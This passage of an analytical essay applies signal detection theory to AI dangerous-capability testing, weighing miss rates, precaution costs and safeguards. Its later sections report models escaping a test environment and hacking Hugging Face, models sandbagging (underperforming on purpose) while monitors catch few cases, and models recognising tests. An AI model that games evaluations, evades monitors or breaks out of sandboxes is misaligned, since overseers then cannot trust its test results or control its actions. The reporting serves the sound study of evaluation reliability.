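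These results depend on the shape of the score distributions. Kaivanto assumes equal spreads purely for mathematical convenience, and there is no particular reason to expect them in capability tests. Some dangerous models might score like harmless ones because testers failed to bring out what they can do. If this happened to one dangerous model in ten, then at the same pass mark the test with a *d*′ of 1 would miss almost 10% of dangerous models instead of 7%. Its advantage over the default would shrink from $1.5 million to about $0.3 million.

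### Red, amber and green zones

Kaivanto uses signal detection theory to reconcile two principles that rival camps apply to AI. Under the weak precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Under the weak innovation principle, regulators should count what society loses when they block an innovation. Kaivanto argues that both follow from a single model in which a regulator must weigh the harm of wrongly blocking an innovation against the harm of wrongly allowing it.

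The best pass mark depends on the ratio of the expected cost of false alarms to the expected cost of misses. If this ratio is very low, the best pass mark is so strict that the regulator would block the innovation almost regardless of the evidence. This is the red zone, where the regulator should act without waiting for more evidence. If the ratio is very high, the regulator would allow the innovation almost regardless of the evidence, which puts it in the green zone. In the amber zone between them, Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring, because evidence could reasonably lead to either decision.

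With finite costs, the best cutoff never reaches a corner of the ROC graph, so someone has to decide how close counts as reaching it. Kaivanto's illustrations use a distance of 0.004, which in the red zone means flagging at least 99.6% of harmless cases. For a test with a *d*′ of 1, this puts the red zone below a ratio of about 0.043 and the green zone above about 23. The running example has a ratio of 0.38, so it is in the amber zone. It would enter the red zone if *L*, the loss from a missed danger, rose from $1 billion to about $8.9 billion, and the green zone if *L* fell to about $16 million.

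The formula for the best pass mark shows why lopsided costs make the test irrelevant. As the ratio moves away from 1, its logarithm grows in size and pushes the mark toward one end of the scale. The formula divides that logarithm by *d*′, so the mark moves further when the test is weak. At *L* = $10 billion and *d*′ = 1, the best mark is 2.8 standard deviations below the average harmless score, and 99.7% of harmless models fail. The test costs $1 million and, before that cost is subtracted, saves about $12,000 on average compared with applying the precaution to every model.

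Kaivanto's zones leave out the cost of testing, so they overstate the range of *L* over which testing is useful. A test with a *d*′ of 1 is in the amber zone when *L* is between $16 million and $8.9 billion, but if the test costs $1 million, it is worth running only when *L* is between about $150 million and $1.8 billion. The break-even *d*′ is lowest, at 0.13, when *L* is $380 million, where the two options without testing are equally good. It rises to 0.75 at $1 billion and 1.6 at $10 billion. It also rises at lower values of *L*, reaching 1.4 at $100 million.

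At *d*′ = 0 there is no amber zone. Any ratio below 1 calls for a red light and any ratio above 1 for a green one, which is the same rule that determines the default action. Kaivanto suggests that this helps explain polarization over AI. People who don't trust the science behave as if *d*′ were zero, so a modest disagreement about how bad each kind of error is leads one group to demand a ban and another to demand no restrictions. For someone who regards the harm as infinitely bad, the light is also red unless the test never misses.

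One way to stay in the amber zone is to limit the scale of a release. Kaivanto gives the example of regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, but doubts that anyone can identify the error costs of general-purpose AI. For a developer in or near the red zone, a limited release helps only if it reduces the possible harm by a larger proportion than the benefits.

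### Pass marks for new drugs

Drug approval poses the same problem, and researchers have data on the consequences of each kind of error. A clinical trial produces a score, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug if the score is high enough. The usual cutoff gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of approval. Statisticians call approving an ineffective drug a false positive, but it corresponds to a *miss* on an AI test, because it lets a harmful product through. Rejecting an effective drug corresponds to a false alarm.

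Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the cutoff and trial size that would minimize the expected harm to patients during and after the trial. They assumed that each drug had a 50% chance of working and that ineffective drugs have side effects. On a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), they rated the harm per patient from approving an ineffective drug at 0.07, based on data about the harm from medical treatment in general. They set the harm from rejecting an effective drug equal to the severity of the disease, which they estimated from deaths and disability in the United States in 2010.

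| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

So the standard 2.5% threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and about twice as lax as it should be for prostate cancer. The published version of the study, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives optimal thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

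Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated what kind of disease would make the standard cutoff optimal. A trial with a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug and a 90% chance of approving an effective one would be optimal for a disease with a severity of only 0.02 that affects about 17,500 Americans. None of the 25 leading causes of death they studied is that mild.

If the best error rate can differ more than twentyfold between diseases, an AI developer has little reason to use the same standard for every kind of danger. A strict pass mark makes sense when failing it triggers a low-burden safeguard against catastrophic misuse, but it should be more lenient when failing would mean withholding a very useful model over a smaller harm.

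Unlike capability testers, the designers of the drug trials can increase *d*′ by recruiting more patients. The best trial for pancreatic cancer has 1,027 patients in each arm and the one for prostate cancer has 2,414, which correspond to *d*′ values of about 2.8 and 4.3. At these sizes, both trials would reject fewer than 2% of effective drugs. AI testers can add questions to make a model's score less noisy, but this doesn't help if the model has abilities that their prompts never bring out.

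## Estimating the harm, the cost of precautions and the cost of testing

Montazerhodjat and Lo could estimate the harm from each kind of mistake in drug approval from medical statistics. An AI developer has no such records for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. It has to make rough estimates of the prior (*p*), the loss from a missed danger (*L*), the loss from a needless precaution (*D*) and the test cost (*c*) from forecasts, risk models and company accounts. But the developer can choose the precaution, and in the running example that choice matters more than a tenfold disagreement about the size of the catastrophe.

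### What the forecasts of harm measure

So far, *p* has included the chance that somebody misuses the model. That is awkward for a capability test, which can show that a model is able to help make a pathogen but not that anyone will try. Flagging a capable model that nobody ever misuses counts as a false alarm, so if one capable model in a hundred led to an attack, a test that detected the capability perfectly would still raise false alarms on the other 99. The formulas also work if *p* is the chance that the model has the capability and *L* is the average harm from capable models, including those that cause none, and these definitions are simpler to use with published forecasts.

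The best-known forecasts concern biology. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how that risk would change if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

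*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* builds a simple model from historical cases, expert judgments and the frequency of similar events. It supposes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack.

| | Forecasting Research Institute (median expert) | *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* |
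|---|---|---|
| Event | human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | epidemic caused by a lone attacker |
| Annual risk without the capabilities | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Annual risk with them | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Extra expected deaths per year | at least 1,200 | 12,000 |

The 1,200 in the table is the extra 1.2 percentage points of risk multiplied by the minimum of 100,000 deaths. The bioterrorism model has a similar extra risk, 0.85 percentage points, but about ten times as many expected deaths, because it implies about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic. Its 12,000 expected deaths are valued at about $100 billion, and at the same value per death, 1,200 deaths come to about $10 billion. Most of the gap therefore comes from the assumed severity of an epidemic, and part of it exists only because the lower figure is a minimum. The median also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed.

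A developer would need to adjust either figure before using it as *L*. Both describe a world in which such models exist, rather than the effect of one release. The institute's experts were also told to assume good results on tests, and a model can pass a virology exam without being useful to an attacker. Their 1.5% presumably already allows for that doubt, which makes it closer to the risk after an alarm than to the risk from a model that has the capability. A developer that used it as *L* and then discounted it again for false alarms would count the same doubt twice.

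Cyber risk has a baseline because attacks happen every day. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the harm that a set of attack scenarios does without AI, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' tactics and techniques. It then estimates how each risk factor changes when attackers have an AI that performs at a given level on indicators such as the hacking benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. Language models supply some of these estimates. Finally, the paper links the factors in a network of probabilities and samples from it many times to get a spread of outcomes.

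The output is a proportionate increase in expected harm. To get *L* for a new model, a developer would have to multiply that increase by the baseline in dollars and subtract the help attackers already get from existing models. The developer would also have to update the inputs, since state-of-the-art benchmark scores from December 2025 are well out of date. If the developer uses the same benchmark as its capability test, a high score will raise both *p* and *L*, which is another way to count evidence twice.

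### Harm that would happen anyway

*L* should include only the harm a release adds beyond what rival models would cause anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that frontier AI companies in the United States are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one company holds back a dangerous capability, another developer may therefore release it fairly soon.

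Suppose in the running example the $1,000 million of harm would build up evenly over a year, and a rival will release an equally capable model without precautions after three months. The developer's release then adds only three months of harm, so *L* falls to $250 million. If nothing else changes, releasing the model untested has an expected loss of $12.5 million, less than the $19 million from applying the precaution. The default action switches to release, and the break-even miss rate rises from 32.2% to 76.8%.

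But the rival would also have provided the model's benefits after three months. If the $20 million of benefits also builds up evenly over the year, a needless precaution loses only $5 million of them. Taking the precaution is then the default again, and the break-even miss rate is 26.2%, which differs slightly from the original rate only because the test still costs $1 million. People who argue that "someone else will release it anyway" usually apply this to the harm and forget the benefits, so their argument is much weaker than it appears.

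The argument also fails if every developer uses it. Each of five companies could subtract the harm that the other four would cause, conclude that its own release adds almost no harm, and release its model. One company's restraint may also lead others to follow. Amodei's essay says that, in his experience, other companies adopt a responsible practice after a few job candidates turn them down for lacking it and tell them so. If a precaution leads rivals to adopt it too, *L* should include the harm averted on their models. I know of no measurement of that effect, and Amodei's evidence comes from his own company's recruiting.

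### What withholding a model costs

A recent case gives a rough idea of *D* when the precaution is to withhold a model. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). They were off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh (2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). No failed capability test caused the withdrawal, but customers lost access to the models just as they would have if one had.

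Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus. That implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day, and about $2.5 billion over twenty days. Anthropic lost at most this much in sales, because the order covered only two of its models. The company also warned investors that such measures could harm its reputation, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026), but that harm would be hard to quantify.

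Revenue is a poor measure of what society loses when a model is withheld. Customers usually value a model at more than they pay for it, which makes the real loss larger, but they can switch to another model, which makes it smaller. Revenue still gives an order of magnitude to compare with the biological forecasts. Spread over a year, expected harm of $10 billion to $100 billion is $27 million to $274 million a day, and a company's revenue of $127 million a day falls within that range. So even if a model certainly had the capability and had no rivals, these figures aren't enough to determine whether withholding it would be worth the cost on biological grounds alone.

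### Safeguards as a cheaper precaution

Safeguards cost far less. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters at Anthropic that screen what users send and what the model writes. The filters increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a later version that refused 0.05% of real traffic and needed one-fortieth as much computing as a simpler filter. The safeguards on Fable 5 triggered more often than that, partly because they also cover cybersecurity and because one session can contain many requests.

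Suppose that safeguards cost a company 1% of its revenue and stop all of the harm. For Anthropic in the second quarter, that would have been about $1.3 million a day. By the same comparison, applying safeguards without testing the model would be better than releasing it with neither tests nor safeguards if the chance that it had the capability was above about 4% at the low estimate of harm, or 0.5% at the high one. Developers of frontier models can rarely claim that the chance is that low. This helps explain why Anthropic applied the CB-1 safeguards without determining whether its model had crossed the threshold.

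In the running example, replacing the $20 million delay with a $2 million safeguard changes the break-even miss rate from 32.2% to

[0.95 × 0.9 × $2 million − $1 million] / $50 million = 1.4%

To break even, the test would have to miss no more than one in seventy dangerous models. Applying the safeguard to every model has an expected loss of only $1.9 million, so a test can save little. Even a test that never missed would leave the developer just $0.7 million better off after paying for the test, and it would not be worth using if it cost more than $1.7 million. When a precaution is this cheap, the developer should nearly always apply it to every model rather than use a test to choose which models get it.

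People can get around cheap safeguards, and a low *D* doesn't reflect this. If the delay would prevent all of the harm and the safeguard only 80%, the safeguard leaves an expected loss of $10 million from dangerous models. Adding the safeguard's own cost brings the total to $11.9 million, which is still less than the $19 million cost of delaying every model. Using the safeguard on every model is better than delaying every model as long as the safeguard stops at least about two-thirds of the harm.

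A test that is nearly useless for deciding on safeguards can still be well worth running to decide on a delay. Once the developer has put the safeguard on every model, it can test whether a particular model is dangerous enough to delay as well. A miss then costs $200 million, which is the harm that gets past the safeguard, and a needless delay costs a further $18 million. The default is to release the model with the safeguard, and the break-even miss rate is 72.9%.

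If the safeguard stops more than about 95% of the harm, no test with a 10% false-alarm rate is worth running, even to decide on a delay. The developer therefore needs to know how well its safeguards work before it can judge the value of its capability tests. It may do better to spend money on studying safeguards than on a more accurate test.

### The price and length of a testing round

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days from first access to final report. Prices are harder to find, but the budget of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for the ability to act autonomously, among other things, gives a rough guide. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026 METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, for work that ranged from evaluating models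 to investigating incidents. If a line of work costs about $5 million a year and covers several evaluations, a single evaluation probably costs the tester no more than a few million dollars, not counting what the developer spends on its own staff and computing.

For a large company, the delay from testing matters more than the testing fee. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $183 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 5%, each day of delay would cost about $9 million in sales, and three weeks would cost about $190 million. A developer that tests while preparing for the launch may lose none of these sales.

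Whether a test is worth running can therefore depend on whether it delays the launch. In the running example, a test that misses 30% of dangerous models is worth running only if it costs less than $2.1 million, including the cost of any delay. If the test costs $10 million, the break-even miss rate falls to 14.2%.

Testing is also likely to take longer as models improve. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang proposed that developers should have to test each new version of a frontier model for a minimum period before their own staff could use it for anything else. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems with more capable models, such as those involving long tasks, memory or many copies working together, are harder to bring out in a short test. Training could continue during the wait. The wait would mainly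 slow research inside the company, and a developer would have to add that loss to *c* along with any lost sales.

### Delays that are not for testing

Amodei announced in his essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files needed to run a copy of it. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic took this precaution without waiting for an alarm, so the cost of the delay belongs in *D* rather than in the cost of testing.

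The same goes for the waiting period in the essay. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which AI helps build better AI. Testers could use those days, but the wait would apply whatever they found.

What these delays achieve is a separate matter from how long they last. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put them into its model of AI progress, and Lifland (2026) gave the results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*:

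| Measure | Median effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

The training delay has such a small effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though Lifland thought the model slightly understated the effect. The waits have a larger effect because they are repeated for each new AI model. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They explained that research slows only a little because it continues with the best AI model already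 in use, which is not far behind the new one.

These results matter for *L*, which counts only the harm that the precaution prevents. A six-week delay prevents very little harm if it only postpones the danger by three days. Its value then depends on whether Anthropic used the time to make the model safer, which the AI Futures Project's estimate doesn't cover. Likewise, a developer that holds a dangerous model back for a month after an alarm and then releases it unchanged has mostly delayed the harm.

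### Harm done by the test

Capability tests can also cause harm themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, had broken out of a closed test environment during a capability test. They reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to get material that would help them complete the test. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) notes that by late August Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their systems had hacked third parties during testing.

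Such harm belongs in *c* because the developer risks it by running the test, whatever the result. Unlike a tester's fee, the expected harm grows with *p*, because a weak model can't break out of anything. If testing a dangerous model in the running example did $20 million of harm on average, that would add 5% of $20 million, or $1 million, to the test cost, doubling it. At a prior of 50%, it would add $10 million.

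Some of this harm might have happened without the test, and *c* should include only the harm that testing adds. For example, a model that attacks another company to finish an assignment could do the same for a paying customer. But testers often work with versions that lack the usual safeguards, so a model may do things in a test that the released product would not. Outside testing also gives thieves another target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for access to public models. METR believed that no sensitive information was lost in either incident.

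A developer can reduce the harm from testing by spending more to isolate the models it tests. This also raises *c*, but by an amount the developer can choose. The July incident may also have provided useful evidence, since it demonstrated the two models' capabilities more convincingly than a score would have, but it would be odd to treat that as a reason to let it happen again.

### Who bears the losses

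The running example counts losses across society, but a developer may count only its own. Most victims of an epidemic would have no connection to the company whose model helped cause it, and their losses could far exceed what the company could pay in damages.

Suppose the developer bears all of *D* and *c* but only 5% of *L*, or $50 million. Its expected loss from releasing the model untested is then $2.5 million. A test with a 10% false-alarm rate would cost it $2.9 million even if it missed no dangerous models, so the developer releases the model untested. Society's expected loss is then $50 million, compared with $17.9 million if the developer had used a test that misses 30% of dangerous models.

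Testing becomes worthwhile for a developer that bears more than 5.8% of *L*, but a developer that bears only a little more than that may still choose bad tests. At 20%, it would tolerate a miss rate of up to 71%, because without the test it would release the model. Society would be better off with the precaution unless the miss rate was below 32.2%. A company can therefore sincerely say that a test is worth running when, for society, it is not.

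The developer's break-even miss rate differs from society's because the developer bears a smaller share of *L* than of *D* and *c*. If it bore 5% of all three, the two rates would be the same. Competition widens the gap because a company that withholds a model loses all the business of customers who switch to a rival, while society loses only the difference in value between the two products.

It is hard to tell how far real companies depart from the public interest. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would do nothing on its own to pace the frontier except admit outside evaluators, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. Precautions may also cost a company less than it fears. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026)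 reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block releases, despite many problems with the idea, because he thinks trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits for the public is worse.

Legal liability and regulation can make a developer bear more of *L*. Subsidizing the test can also help. If a donor or a government paid the $1 million in the example, the developer that bears 5% of *L* would find a test worth running if it missed fewer than 24% of dangerous models.

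## How often capability tests miss a danger

Nobody has directly measured how often capability tests miss a danger, but there is evidence about how they can go wrong. Testers may run too few trials or fail to bring out what the model can do, or the model may deliberately underperform. Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect of too few trials can be. Evidence on the other two problems comes from a handful of cases.

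### Too few trials

Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful output on a share *q* of test prompts, and the developer raises an alarm if it sees even one. If nothing else goes wrong, the miss rate is the chance that *n* independent prompts produce no harmful output, which is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Kaur calculated the miss rate for several values of *q* and *n*. AdvBench, a widely used red-team test set, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight public test suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

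| Harm rate (*q*) | Miss rate with 520 prompts | With 2,100 prompts | With 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

The developer in the running example can tolerate a miss rate of 32.2%. If *q* is 1 in 1,000, it needs ln(0.322) / ln(0.999), or about 1,133, independent prompts to reach that rate. That is roughly twice the size of AdvBench and half the size of the largest suite. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, it needs about 11,300 prompts.

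Kaur assumed these harm rates and did not measure them. A test that finds no harmful outputs only sets an upper limit on the harm rate, *q*. With 95% confidence, *q* is below about 1 in 174 after 520 harmless outputs and below about 1 in 701 after 2,100, so neither result rules out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

The figure of 1,133 also depends on the example's 10% false-alarm rate. When a single harmful output triggers the alarm, that rate holds only if harmless models produce a harmful output on at most about 1 in 10,800 prompts.

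Real test prompts are not independent, because test writers often produce many versions of one template, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ, where *k* is the average number of prompts in a family (the versions of one template) and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, 2,100 prompts count as about 1,105 independent ones. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, this raises the miss rate from 12.2% to 33%, just past the break-even point. With families of 25, it rises to 54%. Kaur calls this correction a first approximation, but a more careful model also raises the miss rate.

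An expert who sends a hundred messages in one conversation, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. But that trial may be far more likely than a fixed prompt to draw out a harmful output. If such a conversation drew a harmful output from a dangerous model one time in ten, 11 independent conversations would be enough to bring the miss rate below 32.2%.

Many capability tests compare a model's score on a set of questions with a threshold, which makes luck less of a problem than in tests that look for rare outputs. One of the biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 60 questions and a threshold of 80%. A model that could answer 85% of such questions in the long run would score below 80% about 11% of the time, while a model well above the threshold would almost never do so.

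Published tests often have too few trials to show that a dangerous capability is absent. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculated how many trials a developer needs to conclude that a model's success rate is below a given safety threshold. They found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too few trials to support the policy claims that came with them. Testers who check the evidence as they go and stop once it is clear need up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. But testing for several capabilities at once requires stricter standards for each, because every extra test is another chance to reach a wrong conclusion.

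Outsiders usually can't check the arithmetic. Kaur looked at nine public reports on frontier models and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the nine reports included information on how similar the trials were.

### Failures that nobody has seen yet

The testers discussed so far knew what they were looking for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. After each session, an algorithm calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a failure unlike any seen before. Testers stop when the limit falls below a tolerance they chose.

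Testers can check the running result as often as they like, although repeated checks would invalidate an ordinary confidence limit. If they choose 95% confidence, there is at least a 95% chance that, when they stop, the true probability of a new kind of failure is below their tolerance.

Li and colleagues tried the rule on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. With a tolerance of 10%, the testers needed 3,045 sessions on average before they could stop. When a cheap automatic judge did most of the labeling, the number of reliable labels they needed fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

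Even this much testing gives only weak assurance, because at a tolerance of 10%, almost one session in ten could still bring a new kind of failure. The rule also counts a deleted file and a workable attack plan equally, so it can't show whether the undiscovered failures are minor.

The guarantee holds only if testers draw their tasks from the same mix that users will bring, or know how the two mixes differ. Testers can meet this condition for accidents in ordinary use, but it is hard to meet for misuse because nobody knows what attackers will ask. Kaur compared the prompts in two red-team benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary users, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attackers' prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how closely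 the red-team prompts resemble real attacks.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation largely determines *q*. It is the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that testers use to try to bring out everything a model can do. As Kaur points out, a harm rate depends on both the model and the test procedure, so a more skilled tester gets a higher rate from the same model.

Several models have scored far higher when someone retested them or counted the results differently. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a hacking test on which GPT-4 Turbo's score rose dramatically. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) lists more cases from companies' reports, and *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites one from ordinary programming.

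| Model and test | Lower score | Higher score | What changed | Did the capability prove dangerous? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, exploiting a common kind of memory bug | 5% | 71% in one attempt, 100% in several | better scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) | no | Barnett and Thiergart |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6, part of an AI research test | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR ran the test instead of Anthropic | not shown | Stein-Perlman |
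| Google DeepMind model, AI research test | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | several attempts instead of one | not shown | Stein-Perlman |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixing software bugs | 33% | 62.2% | more thorough elicitation | no, ordinary programming | *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* |
| GPT-6 Astra, practical biology questions | 63.33% | 90.00% | refusals counted as correct answers | unsettled, but OpenAI assumes so | OpenAI |

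No dangerous model is known to have passed testing because of these gaps. Stein-Perlman, who appears to be describing the same hacking test, says that the model did not have dangerous abilities but that the reasoning used to rule them out was "totally wrong", so the developer reached the right answer by luck. Stein-Perlman also calls the examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that gaps can be enormous, but not how common such gaps are.

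The biology result comes closest to a real miss. GPT-6 Astra passed on its raw score, which was below the 80% threshold, but failed once OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers. The adjusted score is an upper limit because the model might have got some of those questions wrong. In another of OpenAI's four tests for helping novices, models have to find errors in laboratory protocols. Astra scored 41.36% on that test, or 45.37% after the adjustment, against a threshold of 54%, so a developer using only that test would have passed the model. OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats because the model exceeded the thresholds on the other three tests, though OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

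To judge the risk of misuse, testers only have to find as much of a model's capability as an attacker would. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this human-bounding elicitation, because the testers stand in for the attackers and have to be at least as capable. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can do this for amateur attackers, especially if they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. They are less confident about states, which have more money and expertise. If someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the testers lose much of their advantage.

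Testers also have to allow for better elicitation, meaning better ways of drawing out a model's abilities, that appears after release. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that found elicitation could improve performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold. A model that was harmless with the tools available at release might therefore become dangerous when someone builds better ones, even though its weights have not changed.

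A gap between two scores changes a test's result only if the pass mark lies between them. The separation index gives a rough way to convert the gap into a miss rate. For the test that misses 30% of dangerous models and flags 10% of harmless ones, the miss rate rises to 49% if weak elicitation lowers the scores of dangerous models by half a standard deviation. A developer can correct for the shortfall by lowering the pass mark by the same amount, but only if the shortfall is known and is the same for every model.

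### Models that underperform on purpose

A model is sandbagging when it conceals what it can do during a test. To measure how often testers notice, researchers need models they know are sandbagging, so they make their own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at AISI in which one team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers, and another team had to work out which ones were sandbagging.

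In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, a sandbagger, and were confident that the other sandbagger was the only model anyone should deploy. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed but became less sure of the one they had caught, and they classified two of the five models correctly. They had also missed one of two sandbaggers in an easier practice round with different models.

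The testers therefore missed half of the sandbaggers every time, but the sample is too small to reveal much about the true rate. The two rounds involved four different sandbaggers, and the testers missed two of them at the first attempt, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 93% for the miss rate. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of testers are too few to estimate a detection rate.

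Testers can sometimes remove sandbagging without detecting it. When the researchers trained the two sandbaggers from the main round on a single correct demonstration of the test task, both performed at full strength. This result matters more for a capability test than the detection record, because the tester needs to know what the model can do, not whether it was hiding its ability.

This result calls for caution. The researchers deliberately trained the models to sandbag, and sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals might be harder to undo. Demonstrations of *other* tasks did not work. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can demonstrate a skill that no human has, such as finding a kind of security flaw nobody has thought of.

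OpenAI instructed its models to sandbag and checked whether its monitors detected it. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. One monitor read only the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Another was the first layer of the system OpenAI uses on its live products.

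| Monitor and test | Instruction to the model | Sandbagging caught, Astra | Sandbagging caught, Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitor, WMDP | underperform and avoid detection | under 11% | nearly 100% |
| Reasoning monitor, programming | underperform and avoid detection | 0% | did not sandbag |
| Live monitor, WMDP | any version | close to 0% | close to 0% |
| Live monitor, programming | underperform | under 50% | did not sandbag |
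| Live monitor, programming | underperform and avoid detection | 2.1% | did not sandbag |

OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

These rates apply to individual answers, so they are hard to convert into a miss rate for whole models. Suppose a monitor caught 10% of sandbagged answers, independently of one another, and never flagged an honest one. A model that sandbagged on 60 questions would almost certainly set it off at least once. A real monitor also flags some honest answers, and its mistakes tend to cluster, so the testers would do less well. Where the monitor caught nothing, asking more questions wouldn't help.

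The experiment also shows only what Astra can do on request, and there is little evidence about what it does unprompted. According to Transformer, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. This is one researcher's suspicion, and it isn't specifically about tests for dangerous capabilities. AISI looked for unprompted sabotage of AI safety research by Astra and found no instances.

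### Models that recognize a test

A model could sandbag more selectively if it knew when someone was testing it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that at one high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. The rates were much lower in OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding work, at 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. More realistic tests may be harder to recognize, though a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

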